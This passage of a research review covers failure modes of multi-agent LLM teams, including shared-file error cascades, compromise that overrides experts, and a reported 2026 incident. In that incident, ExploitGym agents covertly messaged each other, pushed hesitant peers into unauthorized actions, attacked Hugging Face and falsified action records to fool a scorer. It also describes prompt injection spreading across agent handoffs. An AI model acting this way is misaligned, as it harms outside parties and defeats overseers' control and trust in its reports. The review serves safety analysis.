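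Suppose an agent wrongly writes in the shared findings file that Schedule 3 doesn't apply to contracts signed before 2020. The other 19 agents read this and stop opening Schedule 3 in those contracts. A mistake that would have affected one agent's 50 contracts now affects all the older contracts among the 1,000. A vote won't reveal the problem, because the agents will agree. Models can share errors without any contact, as the section on voting explained, but here the agents agree because they read the same file.

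*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines this kind of failure precisely. An agent adopts a false claim when it commits to the claim or reasons from it, and not when it merely repeats the words. Let *S*(*t*) measure how widely the team has adopted the claim by round *t*. The team has reached a false consensus if

$$S(t) > \tau$$

for a set number of consecutive rounds, where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. The requirement that *S*(*t*) stay above τ excludes errors that the team soon corrects.

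Papers disagree on whether people would do better. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a human colleague might question a dubious result, while an agent typically accepts it as a premise. But *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares the process to informational cascades in human networks, where people also adopt claims because others have repeated them. The spread of errors is therefore an old problem. Agents may be more prone to it, but neither paper bases its discussion of this point on a direct comparison with people.

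Agents can also build on an empty result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident forecast because no later stage checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A coordinator risks the same mistake when it relies on the ambiguous "no issues found" report from the first section.

### Damage by team structure

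Several experiments have measured the damage by deliberately introducing errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* did this with six team workflows answering questions that require several facts. In every combination tested, an error in the team's shared input reduced accuracy more than one given to a single agent. For the contracts, a wrong definition of "cap" in the coordinator's instructions should therefore do more harm than one agent's misreading.

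The paper also tests two ways to predict the measured effects. The first uses a single number for each system, similar to the amplification values that Kim and colleagues used, and it barely predicted the order of the effects (rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.27). The paper's own method, which combines the measured responses of individual agents, ranked the effects much better (0.83 to 0.85) but predicted their size only slightly better, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 instead of 0.27 to 0.29.

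In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, dropped or corrupted messages between agents, or removed part of their content, without altering the agents themselves. The fault took effect in 15,882 of more than 29,000 runs, and 80% of those 15,882 runs failed. Among the failures with complete records, about a fifth gave no immediate signal that anything was wrong. That share was 76% when the fault had removed part of a message, because a report without its list of exceptions can still look complete.

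Team structure seemed to matter a great deal. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for teams that worked in sequence and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Almost all of this advantage came from runs where the fault affected the evidence handed to the final checker or decision-maker, because in a flat team that agent could often get the same evidence by another route. When the fault hit an earlier request or observation, the structures differed by less than one percentage point.

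Changing the structure would achieve less than the headline figures suggest. In matched comparisons, switching to a flat team fixed only 19% to 27% of failed runs, though this was still far more than the 0.2% to 4.5% fixed by switching to a different language model. This supports Cemri and colleagues' prediction, at least for communication faults.

An earlier experiment, described in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), found the opposite ranking. When researchers made individual agents clumsy or malicious, a hierarchical team lost the least performance, 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. Letting agents challenge each other's output and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

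The two results are compatible if the structures protect against different faults. An agent at the top of a hierarchy can reject a subordinate's wrong answer, but if the answer never arrives, it may have no other source. In the contracts job, a coordinator that reviews every list may catch an invented clause, but it can't recover a clause that was lost from a message unless it can read the contract or the subordinate's original notes. Nobody has tested this explanation by injecting both kinds of fault into the same teams.

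Malicious text can spread between agents as mistakes do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which hostile content in shared files reached 60% to 80% of agents over up to eight handoffs. It also notes that CaMeL, a defence that guarantees protection for a single agent, loses that guarantee when one agent calls another as a tool. A hidden instruction in a supplier's contract could therefore affect agents that never open the contract. Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices pass from one agent to another. Ordinary programs can similarly mistake data for code and run it. Programmers can often prevent this by keeping the two apart, but agents read instructions and findings in the same language.

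### Experts outvoted by compromise

A team can also reach a worse answer when no agent is faulty and every message is accurate. In a standard agreement protocol, a correct member's starting value is fixed, and only the decision depends on the other members. In a discussion, however, an agent can abandon a correct answer because other agents disagree. A team may therefore stay within the limit on faulty agents and still lose the right answer.

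*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) borrowed three exercises from research on human teams. In one, four agents had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent received NASA's reasons for the official ranking, which made it the expert. After four rounds of discussion, the team took a majority vote. The error was the number of places each item was from its official position, added up over all 15 items.

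The teams' error on this task was 79% higher than the expert's, and 82% higher when the experimenters told the teams who the expert was. On a similar exercise about a yacht fire, the figures were 56% and 59%. Finding the expert was therefore not the main difficulty. In one exchange, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another agent proposed moving it part of the way as a compromise.

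Pappu and colleagues had a model classify the agents' turns, and two people agreed with 94% of the classifications in a sample of 50 conversations. On two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more did significantly worse (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the gap between team and expert), while teams in which the others deferred to the expert did better (−0.44 and −0.68). On the third exercise, the correlations were in the same direction but not significant. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the losses.

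Teams fell further behind their expert as they grew from two to four to eight agents. Simple averaging would have this effect. If the expert ranks an item correctly and every other agent ranks it eight places too low, the average is off by four places with two agents, six with four and seven with eight. If one saboteur is off by eight places and the others are right, the average is off by four, two and one. Consistent with this, teams lost little when one member was told to sabotage the ranking. Those teams had no expert, so the test doesn't show whether an expert could persuade a team that also contains a saboteur.

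Pappu and colleagues then gave 100 questions from each of five benchmarks to teams of stronger models, sometimes including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their results don't support the abstract's claim of losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is".

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
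| Exam questions (MMLU Pro) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The 41.1% is the relative gap between 28% and 47.5%, so it applies to teams that did not know who the expert was. It compares them with an ideal coordinator that always picks a member with the right answer. When the teams were told who the expert was for each question, the largest gap to that ideal fell to 24%, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. A company couldn't normally name the expert for each question, because that requires knowing who tends to be right on it. Without being told, the teams scored slightly below the best single model on four benchmarks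 and well below it on mathematics.

The evidence is therefore strongest for the three exercises, which used older and smaller models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini), but one of their results is uncertain. When each agent knew something different about the candidates in a student election, naming the experts reduced the excess error from 66% to 17%, with a standard error of 18 points.

Human teams have some of the same trouble. Pappu and colleagues cite research showing that teams of people usually fail to match their best member when they don't know who that is, but reliably do so once they know. Failing to defer to a known expert would then be the problem that is new with agents. However, Pappu and colleagues took the human results from earlier studies and didn't test people and agents side by side.

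Agents also make the opposite error and defer too easily to the group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecasting team in which one agent's correct minority view collapsed under criticism from the others. In the contracts example, suppose one agent has read the amendment that removes a cap and four have read only the master agreement. The first agent's report of "uncapped" is useful to the company even if the other four outvote it, because it shows the coordinator that the agents disagree. The coordinator loses that information if the agent changes its report to match the others.

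### Coordination that nobody asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

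Many of the agents had an impossible task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents already had the right answer through a shortcut, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

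None of the coordinator's usual reasons for assuming independence held in this case. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, many faced the same obstacle, and they shared a false belief about the scorer. Once they could communicate, they also influenced each other. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR found that they joined anyway because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

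Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the others, and certain agents recruited those that had little budget left. The theory of collusion in the section on rewards assumes that members of a coalition want to gain from it. A penalty on an agent's score might not deter it if it is willing to sacrifice that score for the group.

Instructions also spread between agents. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI notes that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. In its example, an agent hesitated over an action it recognized as unauthorized, and another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

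The group was inefficient. Agents invented signals such as "HOLD" and "STOP" to avoid disrupting each other, but sometimes ignored these signals and blocked each other's work, much like the self-organizing coding teams in earlier sections.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They still matter for detecting false completion reports, because Smyth and colleagues did this by comparing reports with the record, which works only if agents can't change the record.

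One incident is enough to refute the assumption that agents are independent because their owner has separated them, but not to show how often that assumption fails. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, but that rate covers only agents that had already found the board and stayed. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of all those launched, and METR's data excludes agents that never used the board.

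One incident is not enough to separate the possible causes. The main model was unusually persistent, the agents had very large budgets and reduced safeguards, and many of their tasks were impossible. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The incident was not completely isolated, since OpenAI found similar communication in training from May onwards, and METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

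METR's evidence has limits as well. Its team spent six days at OpenAI. The two organizations agreed on the seven questions to investigate, but OpenAI set the period they covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that no removal affected its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several mistakes in the model's analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The broad facts are more secure because OpenAI's own account agrees with them, even though it is unflattering to the company.

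Researchers studying volunteer computing had already considered workers who collude, including groups that the coordinator can't identify. Their models assume the groups already exist, while these agents found each other during the job and recruited newcomers as they arrived. That makes it hard to decide in advance how many faulty workers the system should tolerate. A Byzantine agreement protocol among 1,200 members can withstand at most 399 faulty ones, but about 700 of these agents joined the attack.
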